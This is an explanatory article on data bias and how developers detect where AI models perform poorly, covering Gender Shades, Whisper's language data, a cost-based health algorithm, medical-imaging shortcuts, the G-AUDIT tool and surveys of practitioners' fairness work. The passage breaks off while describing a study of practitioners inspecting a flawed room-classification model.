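# Knowing where an AI model will perform poorly: data bias, its detection before deployment, and what developers and users understand of it

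## How a model with a good average fails some people and settings

Machine-learning models, which make up most of what people now call AI, learn from examples. To tell cats from dogs, a program adjusts many internal numbers until its answers fit a large collection of labelled pictures, called the training data, instead of following rules that someone wrote down. To test the model, its makers keep back other examples, the test data, and count how often it gets them right. EU law makes the same division. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the AI Act, defines testing data as data used for an "independent evaluation" of a system before it goes on the market.

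The usual summary of that count is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of all answers, and the error rate is the remainder. Accuracy alone can mislead badly, as an extreme example in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* shows. A model predicts every day for a century that a rare event will not happen, and is wrong on the 25 days when it does. Its accuracy is 99.93%, but it has no predictive power.

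Several parties rely on such figures. The developer is the person or organisation that trains or adapts the model. The deployer uses it in a product or service, and may have had no part in building it. The end user, such as a doctor, recruiter or police officer, acts on the model's output. Practitioner is a looser term for anyone who works professionally on building, testing or deploying an AI product. The model's errors affect patients, applicants and suspects, who often belong to none of these groups.

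### What the average leaves out

Data bias means a systematic difference between the data a model learned from and the people or situations it is used on. It includes errors in what the labels measure, such as when a model is supposed to find who is ill but learns from hospital records that show who was diagnosed. It can arise without anyone being prejudiced. Google's *Fairness*, a lesson for developers, uses the narrower term "data skew" for data in which some groups make up a larger or smaller share than they do in the real world. Both terms describe the data rather than the model's results, and skewed data do not always produce bad results.

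A domain is a recognisable kind of input or setting, such as a language, a hospital, a patient group or a type of image. A slice is a subset of the data that shares a describable feature, so that someone can measure performance on it separately. Snowy roads are a domain even if nobody has photographed them, but a developer with no pictures of snow has no slice to test.

The performance gap is the average accuracy on all the data minus the accuracy on one slice. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, write it for a model *f*, a dataset *D* and a slice Φ in a form equivalent to this:

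$$\mathrm{Gap}(f,\Phi)=\mathrm{accuracy}(f,D)-\mathrm{accuracy}(f,\Phi)$$

The smaller a group of cases is, the less its errors lower a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a model is 96% accurate on 98% of cases and 60% accurate on the other 2%. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 60%, or 95.3%. Accuracy on the weak group is about 35 percentage points below that average, but the group lowers the average by only 0.7 points. Out of 100,000 cases, the model gets 800 of the 2,000 in the weak group wrong, and 3,920 of the other 98,000. A developer who looks only at the average sees a model that is right about 95% of the time, and completely fixing its performance on the weak group would raise that figure by less than a point.

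Someone has to decide how large a performance gap must be to count. Johnson and colleagues treat a slice as underperforming only when the gap exceeds a threshold that the analyst sets. At a threshold of 0.2, accuracy on the slice has to be more than 20 percentage points below the average. The competence boundary, which separates conditions where a model's error rate stays below a stated tolerance from conditions where it does not, depends on a similar choice. The model in the example errs on 4% of ordinary cases and 40% of unusual ones. With a tolerance of 5%, the boundary runs between the two. The same model is competent nowhere with a tolerance of 3% and everywhere with a tolerance of 50%. A claim that a system "works" for some group is therefore incomplete without an acceptable error rate, which depends on what the system is for.

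Performance gaps between slices don't always show where a model is too inaccurate to use. A model that is equally bad on every slice has no gaps, and one with 99.9% average accuracy may still be usable on a slice where its accuracy is two percentage points lower.

### Gender Shades

The founding example of this problem comes from a test of commercial face-analysis software that Joy Buolamwini ran in 2017 as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On the project page, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, she describes how it began. Face-detection software had failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. She then tried her profile picture on several companies' demonstrations. Two did not detect a face, and two gave her the wrong sex. She wanted to know whether the problem was specific to her features or more general.

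*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products that label a photographed face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined the photo collections that researchers were using for such tests. In Adience, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. In IJB-A, which the US government had released as a geographically diverse set, the share was 79.6%, and darker-skinned women made up 4.4%. So they built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These portraits were freely available, and the parliaments had many women. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step medical classification, and the study counted the first three steps as lighter and the last three as darker. They classified people by skin type instead of race because racial categories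 vary between countries and cover a wide range of skin tones. They used binary sex labels because the products did.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the services of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. Most of the portraits were posed and front-facing, which made them easy to classify. The error rates were as follows.

| Group (share of the portraits) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
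|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women (21.3%) | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men (25.0%) | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women (23.3%) | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men (30.3%) | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper labels these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would measure how far to trust a given answer. They behave as plain shares of each group that got the wrong label: weighted by group size, Microsoft's four rates give back its overall 6.3%.)

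Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, and Buolamwini and Gebru remark that a company might have used such a figure to argue that its product was ready for the market. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Breaking the results down by skin tone alone or by sex alone would not have located the problem either. Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, so its 16.5% error rate for "darker skin" averages a very low rate for men and a very high rate for women.

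Overall accuracy depends on the mix of people in the test set as well as on the model. If IBM's system had made errors at these rates on a test set with the make-up of IJB-A, its overall accuracy would have been 94.9% instead of 87.9%, but its accuracy for darker-skinned women would have been the same.

Photo quality cannot fully explain these errors. Some of the African portraits were worse photographs, with more variation in pose and lighting, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistently good and skin types varied most. There, Microsoft's system mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The subset is small, with only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but it shows the same pattern as the full set. Buolamwini and Gebru were cautious about the cause, because darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting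 as male or female that were rare in the training data, which the companies had not disclosed.

None of the three companies reported in its documentation how its classifier did on any existing test of this task. Microsoft warned that its service "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Only IBM's service gave a sign of trouble that an attentive customer could have noticed. It returned a confidence score with each answer, and the scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women.

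### The companies' response and the re-test

Buolamwini sent the results to all three companies in December 2017, before publication. Microsoft replied that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy and was investing in further steps. IBM acknowledged the finding and announced a new version. Face++ had not answered by early February 2018. In June 2018 Microsoft announced that it had enlarged and revised both its training data and internal test data, and had cut error rates for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. Fortune (2018) pointed out that both Microsoft's and IBM's updated systems were still more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women.

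Raji and Buolamwini (2019) independently checked the new versions in *Actionable Auditing*, running the same portraits through them in August 2018. Error on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company, and overall error by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but only halved at IBM, from 34.4 to 16.7. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study had left out. Amazon's system had an error rate of 8.7% overall and 31.4% on darker-skinned women; the system from Kairos, a smaller firm, had rates of 6.6% and 22.5%.

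The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that the publicity caused the repairs, but nobody had measured those two companies in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, also told MIT Media Lab that work on the new model had taken eight or nine months and was not specifically a response to the paper, although IBM had addressed the questions the paper raised. The re-test does establish that the failures were not a fixed limit of the technology, because three companies reduced them a great deal within months once they had a subgroup to measure.

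IBM no longer makes face-analysis software and Microsoft decided to retire its gender classifier, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* from the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. The League no longer gives out the portraits because European privacy law now protects many of them.

Later tests showed that a repair's success on one set of faces was poor evidence of how a service would perform on another. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) tested the services of Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ on photographs of 6,579 cricketers from eight countries, along with deliberately degraded copies. Accuracy on the same male-or-female task ranged from 98.2% for Microsoft to 38.1% for Face++. On Face++, the difference in accuracy between men and women was at most 10 points for players from Australia, New Zealand, England and South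 Africa, but reached 38.5 points for players from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies. Face++ had earlier reduced its spread to 3.6 points on the parliamentary portraits. The photographs were different and the software may have been too, so these results do not show that the earlier repair had stopped working.

By 2026 the original task had become fairly easy for general-purpose models not built for it. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models that take in text, images and sound. On two collections of faces, the models labelled sex correctly at least 94% of the time in seven of eight trials, and one model was right 49% of the time in the eighth. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, Gemini was right 90% of the time on average but 80% of the time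 for Asian women. The three open models estimated the age of people over 70 to within five years in at most 32% of cases. Two of the four models were right less than 40% of the time when identifying a speaker's sex from short voice recordings. The models were now weak in different areas, which nobody could have predicted from the 2018 results.

### Three things "awareness" can mean

For a developer or user, being aware of bias in AI could mean knowing that models can be biased, knowing in which domains a particular model fails, or knowing how badly it fails there.

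The general problem was known well before 2017. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2015 report by the US standards agency NIST, which tested nine gender classifiers and found that all were less accurate on women's faces, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. Readers of that report knew that such software could favour one group, but they could not have told an IBM customer that the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, or that they affected one in three of them. A warning that a product may not always be precise applies to every product, so it does not help customers decide whether or how to use a particular one.

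This section is about knowing where a given model fails and by how much. A deployer who knows the domain where a model fails can keep it out of that domain or collect more data there, and one who also knows the size of the failure can decide which is worth doing. A shop that counts its visitors by sex might tolerate an error rate that would be indefensible in a system that unlocks the door of a women's refuge.

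The size of a failure can be hard to establish even when everyone tests the same group. After its update, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the Gender Shades test. The outside re-test that August found a rate of 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its system gave with confidence above 99%, while the outside auditors had counted every answer.

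## When skewed training data does and does not predict poor performance

A group's scarcity in the training data does not reliably predict that a model will fail on it. If it did, a developer could find a model's weak spots by counting each group's examples, before training and without testing anything. The argument for predicting failure is that a model learns badly from few examples. The face-analysis products of 2017 did worst on darker-skinned women, who were also rare in the photo collections of the time, but their rarity may not explain the result. Gesund.at's *KI erkennt nur, was sie kennt* (2026), an article for Austrian doctors whose title means "AI recognises only what it knows", makes a similar argument about skin disease, from gaps in the image databases to doubts about clinical use.

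A group's share of the training data doesn't show whether the model had enough examples from that group. Two percent of a million X-rays is 20,000 images, which may be enough, while half of 200 probably isn't. Even the number of examples from a group can hide a shortage. Healthcare in Europe reported on models that diagnose cancer from tissue samples and sometimes did worse on one demographic group even when the sample sizes were comparable. The researchers suspect this happens because the groups get particular cancers at different rates. If so, the models had enough patients from the group but too few with the particular disease.

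A model that learns one group less well than others will not necessarily fail on that group, since it may still be accurate enough to use.

### Accuracy and the number of examples

The premise about learning has the best evidence behind it. Training reduces the model's total error over all examples, so a group that supplies 2% of the examples has roughly 2% of the influence on what the model learns. When a rule fits the majority but not the minority, the model tends to learn it anyway. With few examples of a group, the model also has trouble distinguishing what is typical of the group from what happened to be true of those examples.

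A model that outlines the chambers of the heart on MRI scans performed worse for the racial groups that were less common in its data. Esther Puyol-Antón and colleagues tested it in *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2022), using data from 5,903 people, of whom 81% were white and 52% were male. The overlap between the model's outlines and those drawn by people was about 94% for white patients and 86% to 89% for the minority groups. There was no such gap between men and women, who were almost equally represented. The researchers controlled for several other explanations, though they think physical differences between the racial groups may have contributed.

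Speech recognition shows how steep the relation can be. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, described OpenAI's Whisper, a model that learned from 680,000 hours of audio in many languages. They compared the hours of training audio in each language with the share of words the model got wrong. On logarithmic scales the squared correlation was 0.83, and the error halved for every sixteenfold increase in data. Since the fourth root of 16 is 2, this amounts to

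$$\text{error}(n)\approx C\,n^{-1/4}$$

where *n* is the hours of audio and *C* is a constant. If a language with 10,000 hours has an error rate of 10%, the formula gives about 20% for a language with 625 hours. It also shows how expensive a repair by data collection alone would be, because getting the second language down to 10% takes another 9,375 hours.

As with languages, a model tends to do better on facts that appear more often in its training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The open language model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and over 55% when ten thousand did. Obscure questions may be hard for other reasons, so the researchers also trained a smaller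 model with and without certain documents. Without them, its accuracy fell on exactly the questions they would have helped it answer.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of comparison for models that learn from captioned pictures in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They estimated how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five training datasets and tested 34 models on those concepts. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency.

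Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy depended much less on how often a subject appeared in its training data when the model was given relevant documents along with the question. Many current assistants find such documents by searching the web, so they may now answer questions about obscure subjects better than we would expect from how rarely those subjects appear in their training data.

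### A label that measured the wrong thing

Some failures are not caused by a shortage of training data. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examines a well-known example, an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra support.

The health systems wanted to know which patients would need the most care. Hospital records include costs but no direct measure of need, so the developer trained the model to predict costs. Costs depend on access to care as well as illness, and the US health system spent around $1,800 less per year on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient. The model learned this difference and gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score where the programme enrolled people automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic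 conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing." The model would have passed a disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each group, if the evaluators had scored it on costs, because its cost predictions were about equally good for both groups. More records of Black patients would not have helped either, because the model would only have learned the lower spending more precisely.

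Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off for extra support. This raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but changing the prediction target had a smaller effect. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own models, switching the target from cost to the number of active chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%, without adding any patients.

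### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data and that the model uses instead of what it is supposed to detect. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported one in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. They combined X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did.

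X-rays carry traces of where they were taken, such as the machine's image processing or the metal markers that technicians lay beside the patient. A network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time. Any model that can do this can also predict pneumonia from the hospital's rate, without using any signs of disease in the lungs. Such models are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

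The pneumonia model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. A drop like this could have many causes, so Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rates in the training data. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well on the Indiana images as on those from the training hospitals. When the rate was ten times higher at one hospital than at the other, the model's score rose on images from the training hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. Both hospitals had supplied tens of thousands of images, so the problem was the uneven distribution of pneumonia between them rather than a shortage of data from either.

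A second case affects patients within a single hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is plainly visible on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports on a model that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. The model therefore performed worse on patients who had not yet been treated, who have the most to gain from an alert.

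### Instruments that work less well on some people

Data that is plentiful, correctly labelled and free of shortcuts can still carry less information about some people because the instrument works less well on them. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment affects the light. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood. Readings of 92% to 96% do not usually cause alarm. Among such readings at the University of Michigan's hospital, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of those from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

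A model that takes the oximeter's reading as an input inherits this error. It receives the same 94% for a patient who is fine and for one who is in danger, and more examples of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Counting patients or testing the model against other oximeter readings would not reveal the problem, because that requires a more accurate measurement of blood oxygen.

### When the count points the wrong way

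Whisper performs poorly on some languages despite having plenty of training data for them. Chinese had more hours of training audio than any language except English, yet Radford and colleagues list it, with Korean, Hebrew and Telugu, among the languages that did much worse than their hours predicted. They suggest that these languages may have too little in common with the Indo-European languages that dominate the training data for the model to transfer what it learned, that the way Whisper splits text into pieces may suit their scripts badly, or that the recordings may have been worse. Transfer can also help a language with little training audio do better than its hours would suggest, if it resembles several languages that are common in the data.

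Whisper translated Welsh into English very badly, even though its training data listed 9,000 hours of Welsh audio for that task, more than for French or Spanish. Most of that audio was actually English speech that an automatic language detector had mislabelled as Welsh. Across all languages, the hours of training data for each task were a useful predictor of transcription quality but a poor predictor of translation quality, with squared correlations of 0.83 and 0.24 respectively.

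Models sometimes perform best on small groups. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) describes a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency and reports two measures of its performance on the patients in the test set.

| Group | Patients | Agreement with the correct urgency (weighted kappa) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,077 | 0.943 | 0.896 |
| Black | 376 | 0.951 | 0.893 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 262 | 0.873 | 0.897 |
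| Asian | 68 | 0.962 | 0.903 |

The smallest group has the best score on both measures, although 68 patients are too few to prove much. Hispanic patients clearly have the worst score on weighted kappa, which penalises large mistakes more than small ones, but a slightly better score than white patients on macro-F1, which averages performance over the urgency levels. Counting the training data could not have shown which of these measures matters to a hospital. In *BenchX* (2026), a comparison of cancer-detection models, F1 scores at a Californian site also tended to be higher for Asian patients than for white or Black patients. F1 depends partly on how common the disease is in each group, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that the models read Asian patients' scans better.

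Many gaps between groups arise only when someone turns the model's scores into decisions. A model may rank patients equally well within two groups and still give one group consistently higher scores. If both groups share a single cut-off, more healthy people from the higher-scoring group get unnecessary tests. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) separates how well a model ranks patients from the effect of the cut-off, and traces the differences between groups to the shared cut-off. A developer who collected more images to close these gaps might be solving the wrong problem, when moving the cut-off would take almost no work.

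Even when the number of training examples from each group is a good guide to performance, people may be grouping the data by the wrong feature. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) describes a brain-scan model that performed fairly evenly across age, sex and race. Its main performance gaps were between scanner manufacturers, on two types of scan, and Siemens scanners had dominated its training data. Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025), in *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging*, note that most studies of bias in medical imaging look at sex, race and sometimes age, and much less at other features.

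### An audit of the data before training

G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, widens the search to any feature that a dataset records. *Johns Hopkins-FDA Team Builds Tool to Catch Hidden Bias* (Whitehead, 2026) was among the press reports on it in July 2026. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) explains that the tool looks for shortcuts, and that a model can use a feature as a shortcut only if the feature helps to predict the answer and the model can recognise it from its input.

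The tool measures the first as "utility". For a feature *A*, such as the year of a photograph, and a label *Y*, such as malignant or benign, utility is the mutual information

$$MI(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

Here *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the label, and *H(Y|A)* is the uncertainty that remains once the feature is known. The tool also corrects for features with many categories, which would otherwise look informative by chance. A utility of zero means the feature provides no information about the diagnosis.

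The second quantity is "detectability". The auditors train a small network to predict the feature from the image, and measure how much information its predictions give about the true value. They repeat this with a different portion of the data held out for testing each time, so that every image is used in the measurement. If older patients have more cancer, a network might predict age from signs of cancer in the image. To prevent this, the auditors train separate networks on the malignant and benign images when the disease causes what is visible in the image.

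They ran the audit on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out images with missing entries.

| Feature | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The riskiest features describe the photograph rather than the patient. Image size has no medical meaning, but it can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from, and some clinics see more cancer than others. The network could recover the original size even though the auditors had resized every image to the same dimensions.

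To see how much a utility as small as 0.05 could reduce a model's accuracy, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, made it agree with the diagnosis to a chosen degree, and trained a model on them. They then tested the model on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. At the level of utility they had found for the real features, the AUC fell by about 0.2. Few clinics would see this worst case, which assumes a perfectly visible cue whose meaning reverses completely in use.

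A further trial used 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for language that stigmatises patients. On two of three tasks, the clinical specialty gave more information about the label than the patient's race or sex did. Results could still differ by race or sex, because the obstetrics patients were all women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. Another trial used tabular data from 34,386 intensive-care records. The easily detectable features included whether a patient's temperature was missing, which may reflect what staff chose to measure more than the patient's condition.

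The evidence that audits of this kind predict how models behave comes mainly from *Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner from some of the same institutions. It added artificial marks of varying strength to medical images and trained hundreds of models on them. The audit reliably identified the marks that biased the models, including nearly invisible ones.

The zero for skin colour means that skin colour did not help to predict cancer in this collection, so using it as a shortcut would not have made a model more accurate. A model trained on the collection could still perform worse on dark skin. If 2% of the patients had dark skin and cancer were equally common in both groups, utility would be zero however badly the model performed on the 2%. The audit can detect possible shortcuts, but not whether a group has too few examples for a model to learn from. It also cannot detect wrong labels, because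 it assumes that the labels are correct.

The audit can also examine only features that somebody recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin-cancer model that raised 40% more false alarms when clinicians had marked the skin with a pen. It also reports that rulers appear mostly in photographs from cancer clinics. None of the seven features in the table records pen marks or rulers. The audit might detect them indirectly through the year or the image size, or it might miss them. If it flags a feature, a doctor still has to decide whether that feature is a shortcut or a legitimate clue, as age often is. Drenkow and colleagues therefore describe the audit's output as hypotheses.

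### Building on a model whose training data is closed

Predicting poor performance from skewed training data requires access to that data. Kandpal and colleagues could count documents because the models they studied were trained on public datasets. A company that builds a product on a commercial general-purpose model usually cannot do this, and a legally required summary of the data sources would not show how many examples of a given disease came from a given group.

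A deployer can examine the data it uses to adapt a model, but this may reveal little about weaknesses the model already had. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, adapted a general chest X-ray model from Google to a public dataset and compared it with an ordinary model trained for the same task. The general model's internal representation of the images differed significantly between groups in 10 of 12 comparisons by sex and race, against 4 of 12 for the ordinary model. The general model's detection of fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% worse for Black patients than its average across groups. Inspecting the public dataset would have given a deployer the same result for either model.

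*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) used the number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page as a rough substitute for a count of how often the subject appeared in a model's training data. On about 14,000 questions, models generally did better on the more popular subjects. Page visits can therefore help a deployer guess that a chatbot will answer questions about a village less accurately than questions about a capital, but they are not much help in guessing how it will treat a patient.

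Researchers can test a model for bias by changing the input and comparing the outputs. The study behind Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different descriptions of the patient's background and the same clinical details. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich, and more often advised no further tests for those described as poor. The researchers found this difference without counting anything in the training text, and it is hard to see which count would have predicted it.

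Buyers of finished medical products also often depend on what the seller reports. Shannon Walston, who led a 2026 review of subgroup reporting for commercial radiology AI, called the state of that reporting a "systemic problem" in a statement from Osaka Metropolitan University.

Developers can sometimes decide to withhold a model by inspecting its training data, without testing it. A developer who finds no children among the training scans has good reason to keep the model from being used on children, or to collect their scans, before anyone has measured an error rate. The test data usually come from the same source and will probably contain no children either, so the gap in the training data may be the only warning. Inspecting the data cannot, however, justify deploying a model without testing. Balanced group counts would not have revealed the problems with the cost-based health algorithm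 or the faulty oximeter readings, and an audit can find no shortcuts even when the model has barely learned a group. Even Whisper's formula, the best case for forecasting from counts, cannot predict performance without the constant *C* and the exponent, which Radford and colleagues got by testing the model in dozens of languages.

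## What practitioners know and how they find out

Somebody has to count examples, audit the dataset for shortcuts and test the model at a second hospital, usually with a release date approaching. Since 2019 researchers have regularly asked practitioners whether and how they do this work. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 such studies, the latest from August 2025. The studies cover "responsible AI", which includes privacy, safety and explainability. The part that concerns weak domains is usually called fairness, which here mostly means that a system should not treat or serve some groups of people worse than others.

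### Awareness, knowledge and attitude

Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness, knowledge and attitude. Awareness means recognising that problems such as unfairness exist and matter to the organisation. Knowledge means having the skills and training to deal with them. Attitude is how much people value dealing with them compared with other goals, such as accuracy or a quick release. An engineer may be aware that models can fail some groups but not know how to test for it, and may work for a manager who cares more about releasing the product quickly.

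Practitioners' general awareness of fairness has clearly increased, though it does not include knowing where a particular model fails. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work until a researcher asked, and some believed that their work raised no fairness problems. Participants in more recent studies could generally explain why fairness mattered, even when it was not part of their job. Most of these studies interviewed different people, so part of the change could come from who agreed to take part. One exception is a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They felt that AI ethics had become a more serious matter in their field.

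Practitioners who care about responsible AI may still not be thinking about the domains where a model performs poorly. In four surveys that compared responsible AI concerns, privacy ranked first every time, while fairness ranked high in two and lower in the other two.

Practitioners' skill in dealing with bias has not kept up with their awareness of it. In more than 120 of the 161 papers, researchers found that practitioners lacked the expertise or training for the work, even when it was their assigned job. Many had trouble with fairness toolkits, software that computes various measures of how evenly a model treats groups. "Disparate impact" compares how often each group gets a favourable result, whereas "equal opportunity" compares how often the qualified people in each group get it. A hiring model that recommended 30% of men and 30% of women, but 90% of the qualified men and only 60% of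 the qualified women, would look fair by the first measure and unfair by the second. Practitioners in several studies did not understand the difference. Some ran every measure in the toolkit and used the results to argue that their model was fair. Others deleted sex from the data and assumed that this removed the bias, although a model can often infer a person's sex from other information.

Cinca, Costanza and Musolesi (2025), in *Practitioners and Bias in Machine Learning*, gave 22 practitioners with little experience of the subject a take-home task and exercises, and then interviewed them. Bias-reduction techniques helped the participants identify biases in two datasets, but the participants could not remove them completely. They also tended to rely on their own views instead of the measurements. Some personal judgement is unavoidable, since no measure can determine which groups matter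 for a product, but judgement is a poor way to estimate the size of a performance gap.

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners in 23 countries. Participants at first confused fairness with accuracy. Someone who confuses the two will take high average accuracy as evidence that a model performs well for every group. As the interviews went on, participants also talked about data quality, sensitive characteristics and accountability. Their projects used sensible methods, such as balancing and cleaning the data, but inconsistently, and fairness often came second to deadlines, missing features and overall performance.

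Company attitudes have changed less than staff awareness. More than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other development. Start-ups found it especially hard to make time for this work. The nine practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) also described pressure to put speed and efficiency before ethical reflection.

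### Product teams in 2019

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 companies, followed by a survey of 267 people. When interviewees asked what "fairness" meant, the researchers described cases where a system performs differently for different groups in ways that people may find undesirable. That description makes the study unusually relevant to identifying where a model performs poorly.

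Many survey questions went only to people whose earlier answers made them applicable. The numbers of people asked each question in this table are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Subject of the question | Number asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The team had found possible fairness problems in its products | 168 | 49% said yes |
| The team considered fairness when collecting or selecting data | 174 | 58% said yes |
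| The team had measures of fairness to track | 69 | 23% called this very or extremely accurate |
| The team ran automated fairness tests | 69 | 20% called this very or extremely accurate |
| Help with identifying the relevant groups | 214 | 62% thought it would be very or extremely useful |

The figures for measures and automated tests represent only about 16 and 14 people, respectively. Among respondents whose teams had found no problems, 80% suspected that some might have gone undetected. About half of respondents strongly agreed that their team often discovered serious problems only after release, despite running user studies. Only 21% said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, while 36% said their team gave it none.

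Studies since 2023 describe more organised fairness testing. Deng and colleagues cite companies with dedicated procedures for it and developers who do it habitually. However, some of this evidence comes from fairness specialists, who are the most likely to have such procedures.

For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. They chose people who worked with personal data or on systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The Act requires representative data and measures against bias for high-risk systems. The participants knew the privacy rules well and the AI Act less well. Several said that their models did well on average but much worse for particular groups. Participants commonly used improvised scripts to check for this, and none of their organisations had a single set of tools that would meet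 the Act's requirements on bias.

### Looking for failures before release

The most direct way to find a weak domain before release is to look at the model's mistakes. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) studied how 18 practitioners do this by giving them a flawed model. In the scenario, a company wants to help blind people understand the rooms they are in. An intern has trained a model to distinguish bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms, using pictures from a Google search, and has since left. The participants had to decide whether the model was ready for use. They received its accuracy, some sample pictures with its answers, and a confusion matrix, a table showing how often a model gives each answer for each true category.

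The researchers had planted several flaws. The training pictures were high-quality photographs of stylish rooms, whereas users would take everyday pictures at home. Some objects also caused errors. For example, all the living rooms that the model classified as bedrooms contained a sofa that looked like a bed.

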